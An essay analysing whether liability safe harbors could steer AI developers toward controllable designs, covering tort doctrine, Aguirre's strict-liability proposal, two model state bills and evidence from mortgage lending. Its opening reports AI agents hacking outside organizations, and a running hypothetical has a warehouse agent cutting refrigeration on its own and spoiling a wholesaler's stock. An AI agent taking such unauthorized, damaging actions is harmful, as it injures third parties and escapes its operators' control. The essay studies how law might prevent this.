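# Whether liability safe harbors can steer AI developers toward controllable system designs

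## How a conditional liability shield is meant to change design

A liability safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces a company's legal liability if the company meets stated conditions. For example, an American employer that checks a new hire through the federal E-Verify service escapes penalties even if the worker later turns out to be ineligible, according to Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025). Safe harbors might also steer the design of AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed making developers pay for whatever harm their most autonomous, general and capable systems cause, and relaxing that rule for systems that are narrow, passive or weak. The hope is that companies would then choose controllable designs, which let people understand, direct, correct and stop a system in time to prevent harm. Such harm is no longer hypothetical, since agents from OpenAI and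 Anthropic hacked into outside organizations in 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). Regulation of AI development remains thin, and until that changes, tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, will largely govern it, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

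In a hypothetical case, one company (the developer) trains an AI agent, and a warehouse operator (the deployer) uses it to run the refrigeration, with an instruction to cut the electricity bill. The agent switches off the cooling, and $1 million of a wholesaler's frozen fish spoils. The wholesaler cannot sue the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person. California law also now bars defendants from using the defense that the AI acted on its own.

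Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The wholesaler has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach in fact caused the fish to spoil, that the legal connection between the two is close enough, and that it suffered damages. Other developers' practices matter a lot because courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Meeting a government safety standard helps a company less, since it usually counts as only one piece of evidence in the company's favor.

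Under strict liability, the wholesaler has to show that the agent caused the loss, and the developer can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

Product liability holds companies responsible for defective products. Lawyers often call it strict liability, but that is now only partly true. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that liability is still truly strict for manufacturing defects, where an item leaves the factory different from its design. A plaintiff who challenges the design itself must show that a reasonable alternative existed, which comes close to proving negligence. The fish case would be about design, since the software was copied correctly. The wholesaler would argue that the developer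 could have sold an agent that asks a person before turning off the cooling.

Whether a court will consider that argument depends on whether it counts an AI model as a product, and no state court has clearly settled that question for software. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. But negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If the agent had cost the wholesaler money by placing bad orders, and no fish had been harmed, the wholesaler might recover nothing.

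### The forms a shield can take

A statute might protect developers whose agents ask for human approval before any drastic step. If the developer of the warehouse agent met that condition, the effect on the wholesaler's claim would depend on the form of the protection.

| Form of shield | Effect on the $1 million claim |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim, even if the developer was careless in other ways. |
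| Affirmative defense | The developer must raise the defense and prove that it met the condition. If it succeeds, it pays less or nothing. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the wholesaler may disprove this with evidence. |
| Damages cap | The wholesaler can win, but collects no more than a fixed sum. |
| Return to negligence | The wholesaler loses the strict liability claim and must prove carelessness. |

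Legislatures can combine these, for instance by making a cap available only to a defendant who proves compliance. They have also used some of them without requiring a particular design. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from liability for crimes that other people commit with their products, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear plants' liability for an accident. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* discusses both statutes. Neither reserves its protection for safer guns or reactors, so neither gives engineers a design standard to meet.

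Other proposals tie protection to an official judgment. One US Senate bill would have barred punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award as punishment, for drugs and medical devices that met federal standards and for federally approved aircraft. *Punitive Damages and Regulated Products* (1993) objected that this would take away an important safety incentive from the makers of some of the riskiest products, even though victims could still claim ordinary compensation. For AI, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight receive protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball compares a full safe harbor, one limited by the size of the harm, and a rebuttable presumption.

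Aguirre's proposal takes the last form in the table. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a related structure. The bill would make developers strictly liable when a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations causes a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill does not cover narrow, single-task tools, so their developers remain subject to the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability, which the bill leaves in force.

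### What a shield is worth

A shield's value to a company is the difference between its baseline liability, which it would face without the shield, and the liability it still faces with it. To use invented figures, suppose the warehouse agent has a 5% chance of spoiling the fish each year. A confirmation step, which requires a person to approve any shutdown, reduces that chance to 1% and costs the developer $10,000 a year.

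Shavell's model adds up two costs: the spending on care, x, and the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident given that care, p(x), times the size of the harm, h. Society does best where x + p(x)h is lowest. The confirmation step costs $10,000 a year and cuts expected harm from $50,000 to $10,000, so the total falls from $50,000 to $20,000. Under strict liability the developer bears the whole total, so it adds the step. Under negligence, the developer adds the step even without a safe harbor if courts regard it as reasonable care, because it then pays $10,000 for the step and owes nothing when fish spoils anyway.

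For a careful developer, moving from strict liability to negligence is worth $10,000 a year, the expected harm that remains despite care. The same move is worth nothing to a developer who is already under negligence. Full immunity might still tempt that developer, but only if meeting the condition cost less than the $10,000 of care it replaced, which would be a bad bargain for the wholesaler.

A safe harbor offers AI developers little if they already face little liability, and the present baseline looks low. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes an implicit liability wall around software: developers disclaim responsibility in their user contracts, and lawyers have struggled to define a reasonable standard of care for programmers. Weil argues that a developer who carries out the customary training, testing and evaluation is unlikely to be liable if someone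 then breaks through the safeguards and runs a massive scam. This protection is incomplete, and courts have begun to hear suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. Still, a legislature that wants to offer protection from strict liability will probably have to impose strict liability first. According to *Liability rules and standards*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, the US National Cybersecurity Strategy recommended safe harbors in connection with new liability rules.

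Juries may lower the baseline further. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors accounts of accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, so they had to reassign this blame. In between 27% and 73% of the cases, depending on the method of calculation, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company that deployed the system. The threat of liability is also weaker for very large harms because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. Any harm beyond that limit gives the company no further reason to take care or to want a shield.

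*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict or product liability applies cleanly when an AI system works as a bounded tool with a defect, and less cleanly when the harm results from extended authority to plan. If that is right, the maker of a simple refrigeration controller could face a clearer legal threat under existing law than the maker of a general agent, whereas steering developers toward controllable designs requires the opposite.

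### What certainty adds and what it takes away

The calculation above assumed that courts know what reasonable care is and that developers know what courts will decide. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, dropped the second assumption. In their model x stands for how risky a company's conduct is, L(x) for the cost to other people, and F(x) for the chance that a court finds the conduct too risky. At the socially best level x*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

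[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*).

A company has an incentive to take too little care because it may escape liability and leave others to bear the added harm. It also has an incentive to take too much care, because a little more risk raises the chance of paying for the entire loss. Either incentive can be stronger, depending on these probabilities and losses. When the standard is known and correctly set, both distortions vanish and companies comply exactly.

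A safe harbor offers certainty that negligence law often does not. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that vague terms such as the reasonable person standard leave people unsure what they mean. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make an economic case for more predictable liability. If courts sometimes punish safe firms by mistake, some of those firms will stay out of the market even though society would gain from their work. A regulator that identifies safe designs in advance can draw them in by limiting their liability. The protection should be complete if the regulator never approves an unsafe design, or if even an unsafe design does more good than harm without precautions. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce damages. This reasoning favors a partial shield for highly autonomous AI,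 where an unsafe design could do great harm. But the model treats each firm as either safe or unsafe from the start, so it explains why a shield might bring more safe firms into a market, but not whether an unsafe firm would redesign its product to qualify.

The argument for redesign rests on the second thing a safe harbor adds, a named target. Weil points out that in negligence cases after a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large SUV. Similarly, a court might ask whether the developer tested its warehouse agent, but not whether a warehouse needs an agent with that much freedom. More generally, Shavell notes that negligence fails to restrain whatever courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development or the amount of an activity. A careful developer with agents in a hundred warehouses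 pays for none of the $1 million in expected losses the agents impose on other people each year. A legislature can address the agent's freedom directly by making protection depend on how much the agent may do alone.

Strict liability alone would also make the developer consider autonomy, along with every other way of reducing harm, including ways legislators don't know about. A safe harbor weakens this broader incentive. Suppose a temperature alarm costing $4,000 a year would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.2%, lowering expected losses by $8,000. A strictly liable developer would buy the alarm, but one with full immunity for its confirmation step would have no legal reason to. If the shield instead returned the developer to a negligence standard, its incentive would depend on whether courts came to treat alarms as part of reasonable care. The form of the shield therefore determines how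 much incentive remains to do more than the condition requires.

People tend to go exactly as far as a safe harbor allows. Texas Law reports an example from the legal scholar Susan Morse: if officials tell lobbyists that nobody will question a meal costing up to $10, lobbyists will tend to spend exactly $10. The effect can be large. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of their enrollment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, and the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. A safe harbor doesn't make conduct outside it illegal, but Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that the intermediaries who apply such rules often behave as if it did. An AI shield could have the same effect if insurers or corporate buyers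 refused every system outside it, including safe ones.

### From legal protection to less harm

For a liability shield to steer design, companies must want the protection and change their products to get it, rather than collect it for something they would have built anyway. The change must have a lasting effect on how the product works in use, and it must reduce harm. The legislature loses little if companies ignore the shield, but if they take it and harm does not fall, victims have given up claims and received nothing in return.

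In that second outcome, called compliance theater, companies meet the formal conditions of a rule, but the change is not real or does not reduce the harm that the rule addresses. In the 1990s, for example, the US Department of Education treated a college's athletics program as nondiscriminatory if the ratio of female to male athletes was close to the ratio in the student body. The rule encouraged colleges to create places for women, but some met the target by cutting men's wrestling and gymnastics, which can fix the ratio without adding any places for women. In the warehouse, the developer might ship the confirmation step with a setting that turns it off, in which case the change exists mainly on paper. Or the step might work as described, but a night manager with forty requests on the screen might approve them all unread, and the fish would spoil as often as before.

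Four questions test whether a shield has worked in any industry:

1. Take-up: did companies seek the protection, and how many of them? This is often the easiest thing to count and proves the least, since the maker of a spam filter would qualify for a narrow-AI shield without changing a line of code.
2. Design change: did companies build something different because of the shield? An answer needs a comparison, with the same companies before the rule or with similar companies that it did not cover.
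3. Safety change: did the harm become rarer or less severe, and can researchers separate the shield's effect from everything else that changed at the time?
4. Gaming: did companies satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose, for example by relabeling a product, splitting it into parts that each qualify, or stopping exactly at the threshold?

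## The proposal to shield AI that is narrow, passive or weak

Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made his proposal in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which urges governments to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). People often use that term loosely for human-level AI, but Aguirre uses it for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system that combines all three at the level of top human experts could replace people wholesale, and he does not think people could control anything far beyond that level. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which may be extremely capable but does not fully combine the three.

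Liability is one of four measures in the essay, along with public accounting of compute (the computing operations used to train and run a model), hard caps on compute, and tiered licensing. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre argues for adding liability mainly because it could be done quickly. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, he reasons, so a legislature could immediately toughen the rule for the most dangerous systems and leave detailed standards for later.

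### Strict liability by default

Under the proposal, creating or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers explosives and wild animals. Liability would be strict. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies, which would then divide the amount among themselves. If the warehouse agent fell under this rule, the wholesaler could claim its full $1 million from the developer, even if the company that hosted the model shared the responsibility. The rule would not apply to end users.

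Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre proposes this because lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines that mean little to such large companies. Personal liability also helps a little with the judgment-proof problem, because the threat of prison does not depend on whether the company or its executives could pay for a catastrophe. Judges could also order a developer to halt work that put the public in danger.

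### Five ways out

A developer could escape the strict rule by meeting any one of five conditions, which Aguirre lists in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*:

1. Low compute: training and operation stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. He suggests caps of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model, so the threshold would be 10²⁶ and 10¹⁹ at most.
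2. Weak: the system performs, roughly, below human expert level at its intended tasks.
3. Narrow: it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, and its developer designed and trained it specifically for them.
4. Passive: it has very little ability to act or to carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
5. Guaranteed controllable: the developer can prove that the system is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis shows a negligible level of expected harm.

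For the first condition, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of its compute. For the others, it prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A government agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, then approves the safety case. Aguirre leaves the exact definitions to groups of companies working with nonprofits and agencies, which would let the industry help write the terms of its own exemption.

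If a system qualifies, its developer returns to the negligence standard rather than gaining immunity. A careless developer would still owe the wholesaler for the fish if the wholesaler could prove the carelessness.

The fifth safe harbor, for systems whose expected harm is negligible, is probably worth the least to developers. Strict liability for such a system would cost its developer almost nothing, so losing the protection would add little beyond legal fees and the executives' personal liability. Proving to an agency that the expected harm is negligible could be very expensive. Most developers would presumably try to qualify for one of the other four, which limit how powerful or independent a system is but don't require that anyone be able to control it.

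A system also has to meet only one of the conditions, so its developer has to give up only one of generality, autonomy and power. A purpose-built refrigeration controller would count as narrow even if it cut the power without asking, and adding a confirmation step would give its maker no further protection. But a general agent with a confirmation step should fail the test for passivity if the customer can turn the step off in the settings, because that modest modification makes the agent autonomous.

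The low-compute condition is hard to game through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, because Aguirre's accounting rules add the large model's compute to the small model's total. Better training methods are harder to deal with. Aguirre cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if that happened.

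### Which systems would qualify

Aguirre gives examples for each property, including OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and o3. Other examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero, which learns to play games without being told their rules.

| Property | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Self-driving vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
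| Generality: has a wide scope, does tasks outside its specific training and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence: matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

He rates none of these as strong in all three columns of his scheme. He also describes three kinds of system that would keep ordinary liability because they lack one of the three properties. A trustworthy but limited personal assistant is general and autonomous but weak. A self-driving car is narrow, and would remain subject to considerable existing regulation. A highly capable general system could qualify if it were largely unable to act independently.

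Some of the examples are now dated. GPT-4 was a fair example of a passive system because it mostly just answered questions, but developers now sell their leading models as agents, and fewer of those could count as passive. A later section discusses whether anyone can apply these definitions reliably.

Even if the definitions work, the scheme has a gap, because the three properties describe how a system might do harm by itself and are a poor guide to what a malicious person could do with it. In a footnote on licensing, Aguirre remarks that an expert virology system should probably face extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. His liability rules contain no such exception, so the same system could claim a safe harbor on both grounds.

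Aguirre expects liability to be the main safeguard only until regulation arrives. Compliance with regulation would then become the safe harbor, and lighter rules would replace the exemptions for weak, narrow and passive systems. His proposed tiers require nothing of a system that is weak, narrow and passive. A system that lacks two of these limits would need registration and independent audits, and one that lacks all three would need official approval of its safety plan before training began and an off switch that nobody could remove. He writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public", and compares AI with aviation and medicine, where agencies check products in advance. At best, he hopes strict liability will lead companies not to build full AGI until they can make it safe and controllable.

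### The two model bills

The Future of Life Institute's earlier advice to Congress graded liability by training compute. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) recommended strict liability for general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. For those trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved otherwise. Domain-specific systems would remain under their domain's ordinary law. A year later, the essay added autonomy to these criteria. In July 2026 the Institute published two model bills for state legislatures, and neither includes Aguirre's five safe harbors.

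The first is Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, the bill with the threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Deaths from all of one developer's models over twelve months count together, so a hundred separate fatal accidents could meet the threshold. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model is jointly liable, including the maker of a base model that another developer later modified. Deployers, universities and end users are exempt, and a frontier developer cannot use a contract to pass the cost on to them. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, remains strictly liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen, including one caused by somebody else's modified version.

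Under the ARCH Act, human control over a model does not reduce the developer's liability for a catastrophe. One of the bill's stated purposes is to compensate victims without making them prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control", and a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Two developers whose models cause the same catastrophe owe the same amount, even if one built elaborate oversight and the other built none. Oversight still benefits a developer if it makes a catastrophe less likely, but the bill does not separately reward choosing a less autonomous design.

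The bill is meant to reward narrowness. Strict liability applies to a "frontier AI model", defined as one that can perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. The exclusion for single-task models, however, provides that a model designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained environment is not a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. Read literally, the exclusion affects the rule on published weights, which uses the same term, but not the strict liability rule.

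Many single-task models would be excluded from the bill anyway because they work in only one cognitive domain. But a tool for finding software flaws has to analyze code and plan attacks, which might count as two domains, so its maker could not be sure it was excluded. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill lists narrow, single-task tools as excluded, so the intention is clear, and a legislature could fix the text by changing one phrase.

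Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the second bill, gets this wording right. It also treats human control quite differently. The bill declares frontier models to be products, which would settle the question that state courts have left open, and it makes their developers the manufacturers. A victim must still show that the model was defective. In deciding that, the court must consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and countermand the model, and could have prevented the harm. The appropriate controls depend on the model's autonomy:

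- If it works interactively under human direction, a person approves each action or output.
- If it works under human supervision, a person can monitor it in real time and intervene.
- If it works autonomously within a bounded domain, its designers set limits on what it may do, and people monitor it, update it and can halt it.

The list has no entry for a model that works autonomously without a bounded domain, the kind Aguirre worries about most. The developer of such a model would have no listed control to cite.

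Under the bill, a model can be found defective despite its controls if they are impractical to use under realistic conditions. In the warehouse example, the night manager with forty requests on his screen could technically have stopped the shutdown. A court would consider how long he had before the fish thawed, whether the screen showed him what was at stake, and whether his employer let him overrule the agent in practice. It would also consider whether the developer had tested the confirmation step under such conditions or only in a laboratory.

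Complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability", and neither does keeping up with the state of the art. Developers must keep logs, test results and records of who could shut the model down for at least six years. If the records for the relevant period are missing, the court may assume they would have counted against the developer.

The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is less clear than the bill about who would be liable. It says only frontier developers would be, then lists distributors and deployers among those who can be jointly liable. Under the bill, distributors and deployers can be liable to the extent that their own conduct helped cause the harm, so the warehouse operator might have to pay too. The summary also makes training with 10²⁶ operations a condition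 of coverage, but in the bill that is one of two ways to become a frontier developer, the other being to control a sufficiently dangerous general model.

### Approval in advance or judgment afterwards

Under Aguirre's proposal, a passive system is exempt from the strict regime before anything goes wrong. The product liability bill covers a model based on what it could do *without* meaningful human control, so good controls never exempt the model and only improve the developer's chances once someone has sued.

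Deciding in advance whether a system qualifies has several advantages for steering design. The developer knows what it will owe while it is still choosing a design, and can show the approval to an insurer or a customer. An agency can employ engineers to examine the confirmation step, whereas a jury hears about it from experts paid by each side. The developer has the burden of making its case, which Aguirre expects to encourage transparency and record-keeping. A known standard also removes the distortions that Calfee and Craswell found when companies have to guess what a court will decide.

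The agency has to guess instead, probably from a demonstration in which the confirmation step worked, with one request on the screen and an attentive tester. If it approved the agent on that basis, the developer would still be shielded after the first spoiled shipment, and the wholesaler would have to prove negligence against a company with an official certificate. Aguirre's outline includes no procedure for withdrawing approval when customers start using a system differently or the developer updates it.

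A court that decides after the harm knows about the forty requests, so a developer gains little from a control that nobody can use. But the outcome is uncertain. The bill gives courts several considerations about control, six about safety and security, and six about testing, without weighting them, so two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same confirmation step. Hindsight may also make the control look worse than it was, because by the time of a trial it has already failed to prevent the harm.

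A design factor of this kind also adds less to a developer's incentives than it appears to, because suing over a design is already close to suing for negligence, as the previous section explained. Good controls would protect a developer about as much as reasonable care does now. A legislature that wanted to combine advance approval with a design factor could let approval create a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favor, which a victim could overturn by showing that the controls were impractical in real use. Developers would lose some of the certainty they want, but victims could challenge an approval the agency gave by mistake.

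### Objections to strict liability

Safe harbors from strict liability make sense only if strict liability itself makes sense, and Ramakrishnan argues that it does not for general models. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and empties it, or a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. A general rule of strict liability would make the original developer pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that. Because the developer captures only part of the benefit of a widely useful model, having to pay for all of the harm might lead it to withhold useful functions.

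He argues that generality makes this worse because the maker of a general model, unlike the maker of a narrow one, cannot foresee most of the ways people might abuse it. That makes the risk harder to insure.

The Future of Life Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability. American law treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In its 2024 advice, the Institute argued that advanced general models meet both conditions, because nobody can fully anticipate their behavior and only a handful of companies can afford to train them. The argument about common use is the weaker one, since many people use these models even though few companies train them. The ARCH Act makes the argument unnecessary by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous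 by statute.

I think the disagreement comes down to what a developer would do when faced with a cost it cannot predict.

If a developer can build something narrower or more closely supervised, strict liability steers design as Aguirre hopes, and safe harbors help by giving the developer a shielded alternative. Ramakrishnan has the better case if the developer's only options are to hold back useful models or to carry on and risk bankruptcy.

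The ARCH Act meets part of his objection by covering only catastrophes, which excludes the crypto wallet and the misdiagnosed patient. It still covers large-scale misuse, and the Institute's leading example of a catastrophe is a model that helps somebody develop a bioweapon. Aguirre's own version covers any harm, however small. Several US senators from both parties would go further on misuse and make the users of advanced models, as well as their makers, civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

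Supporters of strict liability also argue that it is fairer and that negligence is hard to prove. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, favors it because it would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to make fortunes. The Institute adds that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a more modest remedy for that problem. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Such a rule would make negligence claims easier to win, so developers would gain less from a safe harbor that returned them to negligence.

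Ramakrishnan also worries that liability of any kind may discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, because doing so creates evidence for people who later sue them. Aguirre expects safe harbors to have the opposite effect, because a developer cannot write a safety case without investigating. That works for developers who apply, but those who see no chance of qualifying still have an incentive to stay ignorant. The product liability bill puts some pressure on them to investigate by making inadequate testing a factor in whether a model is defective.

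That bill, however, relies on product liability, which generally depends on a company selling or distributing something. Ramakrishnan points out that such liability will miss harm from models that developers use only inside their own firms. The ARCH Act is broader, since it covers catastrophic harm from a frontier model whether or not anyone has sold it.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objects to leaving AI liability to the states. He argues that the norms of AI are too new for existing tort law, that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply it consistently, and that a patchwork of state rules would hurt small developers most. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that he underrates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. The patchwork objection applies to both model bills, since each state would pass its own version.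 The expertise objection applies more to the product liability bill, under which juries would assess control mechanisms, than to Aguirre's plan for approval by a specialist agency.

The Future of Life Institute has since returned to proposing preventive regulation. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

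## Mortgage lending, where the shield depends on product features

American mortgage law has had a structure much like Aguirre's since January 2014. Lenders face a liability that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, and they can avoid it by making loans with certain features. Lenders' detailed records of each loan's terms and repayment have let economists measure how the shield changed mortgages and how closely its conditions track risk.

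### The rule and the loans it protects

During the housing boom of the mid-2000s, some lenders approved mortgages with little or no proof of the borrower's income, trusting that the house would cover any loss. In response, Congress included an ability-to-repay requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Before making a loan, a lender must determine in good faith, from verified information, that the borrower can afford it. If the lender fails to do so, the borrower has three years to sue for damages and can use the failure as a defense against foreclosure for as long as the loan lasts. An investor who buys the loan takes on the liability too.

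The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that wrote the detailed rule, listed eight things for lenders to consider, including income, employment and credit history. It did not say what combination was good enough. A lender could consider all eight and still lose in court, because the underlying standard is whether its judgment was reasonable.

A "qualified mortgage" gives the lender more certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Ability-to-Repay Rule*, the standard version had to meet these conditions:

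- The borrower's payments cover the interest and some of the principal, so the debt never grows and there is no interest-only period.
- There is no balloon payment, a large sum that typically falls due at the end of the loan.
- The loan lasts no more than 30 years.
- Upfront points and fees come to no more than 3% of the loan, with exceptions for small loans.
- The borrower's monthly debt payments are no more than 43% of monthly income before tax. For this test, the lender uses the highest mortgage payment due in the first five years.

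The lender's protection depends on the loan's price. If the annual percentage rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above the average for borrowers with good credit, the lender gets a full safe harbor, and the borrower's claim fails once a court finds that the loan met the conditions. On a more expensive loan, the lender gets only a rebuttable presumption. The borrower can still win by showing, for example, that the payments and other debts the lender knew about left too little to live on.

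The 43% cap did not apply to most of the market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and any loan they were eligible to buy could count as qualified even above 43% if it avoided the banned features. Similar rules covered federally insured loans. The cap therefore mattered mainly for "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and made up about 5% of the market in 2014.

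### What happened at the 43% line

This exemption created a natural experiment. *Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) studied about 1.2 million fixed-rate home-purchase loans from 2010 to 2015. In January 2014, a jumbo loan with a debt ratio of 44% lost its protection, while a jumbo loan at 43% kept it. A smaller loan at 44% also kept it because of the exemption. If the rule changed lending, the jumbo loans above the cap should have diverged from both other groups only after that month.

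Before the rule, average interest rates on jumbo loans above and below the cap were typically within 5 basis points of each other (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Afterwards, rates were 10 to 15 basis points higher above the cap than below it. On an average jumbo loan of about $640,000, that adds $13,000 to $20,000 in interest over 30 years.

The premium was about the same from just above the 43% cap up to 50%. If it had arisen because safer borrowers moved below the cap and left riskier ones to pay more, it should have been highest just above 43%, where moving is easiest. Using the smaller, exempt loans as a second comparison group gave nearly the same result.

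To measure the effect on the number of loans, DeFusco and colleagues had to estimate how many jumbo loans lenders would have made at each debt ratio without the rule. They divided the number of loans in each one-point band by the number with ratios of 38% or less, which a cap at 43% should not affect. Then, for each band, they calculated:

expected jumbo share in 2014 = jumbo share in 2013 + (exempt share in 2014 − exempt share in 2013).

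This method assumes that, without the rule, the jumbo market would have changed in the same way as the exempt market. When the researchers tested the method on data from 2000 to 2013, before the rule existed, its median error was below 1%.

In 2014, lenders made about 35% fewer jumbo loans above the 43% cap than this calculation predicted. Extra loans at or just below the cap accounted for 20 of those 35 percentage points. The other 15% of the affected market disappeared. Under other assumptions about where below the cap the extra loans began, the estimated loss ranged from 9% to 18%.

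A typical borrower above the cap could get under it with a modest change. In the researchers' example, someone who earns $6,663 a month borrows $622,000 and pays $2,998 a month, or 45% of income. Borrowing about $594,000 instead would lower the ratio to 43%. The borrower could do this by making a larger down payment or buying a cheaper house.

Some borrowers seem to have switched to adjustable-rate mortgages, which had lower initial payments and so lower debt ratios. This let them meet the cap by exchanging the risk of a high debt ratio for the risk that their payments would rise later. When DeFusco and colleagues included adjustable-rate loans, they found that a third of the affected loans had moved below the cap and 10% had disappeared. They estimate that switching explains at most 12% of the fixed-rate loans that seemed to disappear, so it was a small part of the response.

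Lenders also redesigned their adjustable loans. Several reported delaying the first rate change to five years or later, according to the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019). The rule's payment test covers the same five years. The delay helped borrowers, since loans during the boom had low "teaser" rates that jumped after two or three years, but it did not protect them from a jump in year six.

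### Why a small legal risk had a large effect

Before the rule took effect, the CFPB estimated that a borrower who sued within three years would win almost $30,000 on average, and that one who raised the defense in a foreclosure would win more than $50,000. It expected few suits, so the expected cost, spread over all unprotected loans, came to between 3 and 10 basis points on the interest rate. The premium that lenders actually charged was at or slightly above the top of that range. The agency also predicted that relatively few borrowers would be unable to get a loan.

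Most of the loans that disappeared or shrank must have done so because of lenders who wouldn't make unprotected loans at all. Borrowers' dislike of the higher rates is too weak to explain the change. DeFusco and colleagues cite earlier research in which a rise of a full percentage point led people to borrow only 2% to 3% less. By that estimate, a premium of 10 to 15 basis points would shrink a loan by less than half a percent, whereas the borrower in the example had to cut the loan by 4.4%.

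Brokers are part of the explanation. A lender that gets sued needs paperwork showing that it checked the borrower's finances. If a broker collected the paperwork, the lender pays for the broker's carelessness, which is hard to prevent by contract. After the rule, the share of jumbo loans above the cap that came through brokers and other third parties fell by about 30 percentage points relative to the share below the cap. The average legal cost was small, but it was higher for lenders that relied on brokers. Those lenders might find the business no longer worthwhile, while lenders that did their own checking could continue at a slightly higher rate.

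AI developers often depend on other companies in the same way. Suppose the developer of the warehouse agent kept its shield only if each customer used the confirmation step properly. It might stop selling to customers it could not monitor, even if the expected cost of a lawsuit was a tiny part of the price.

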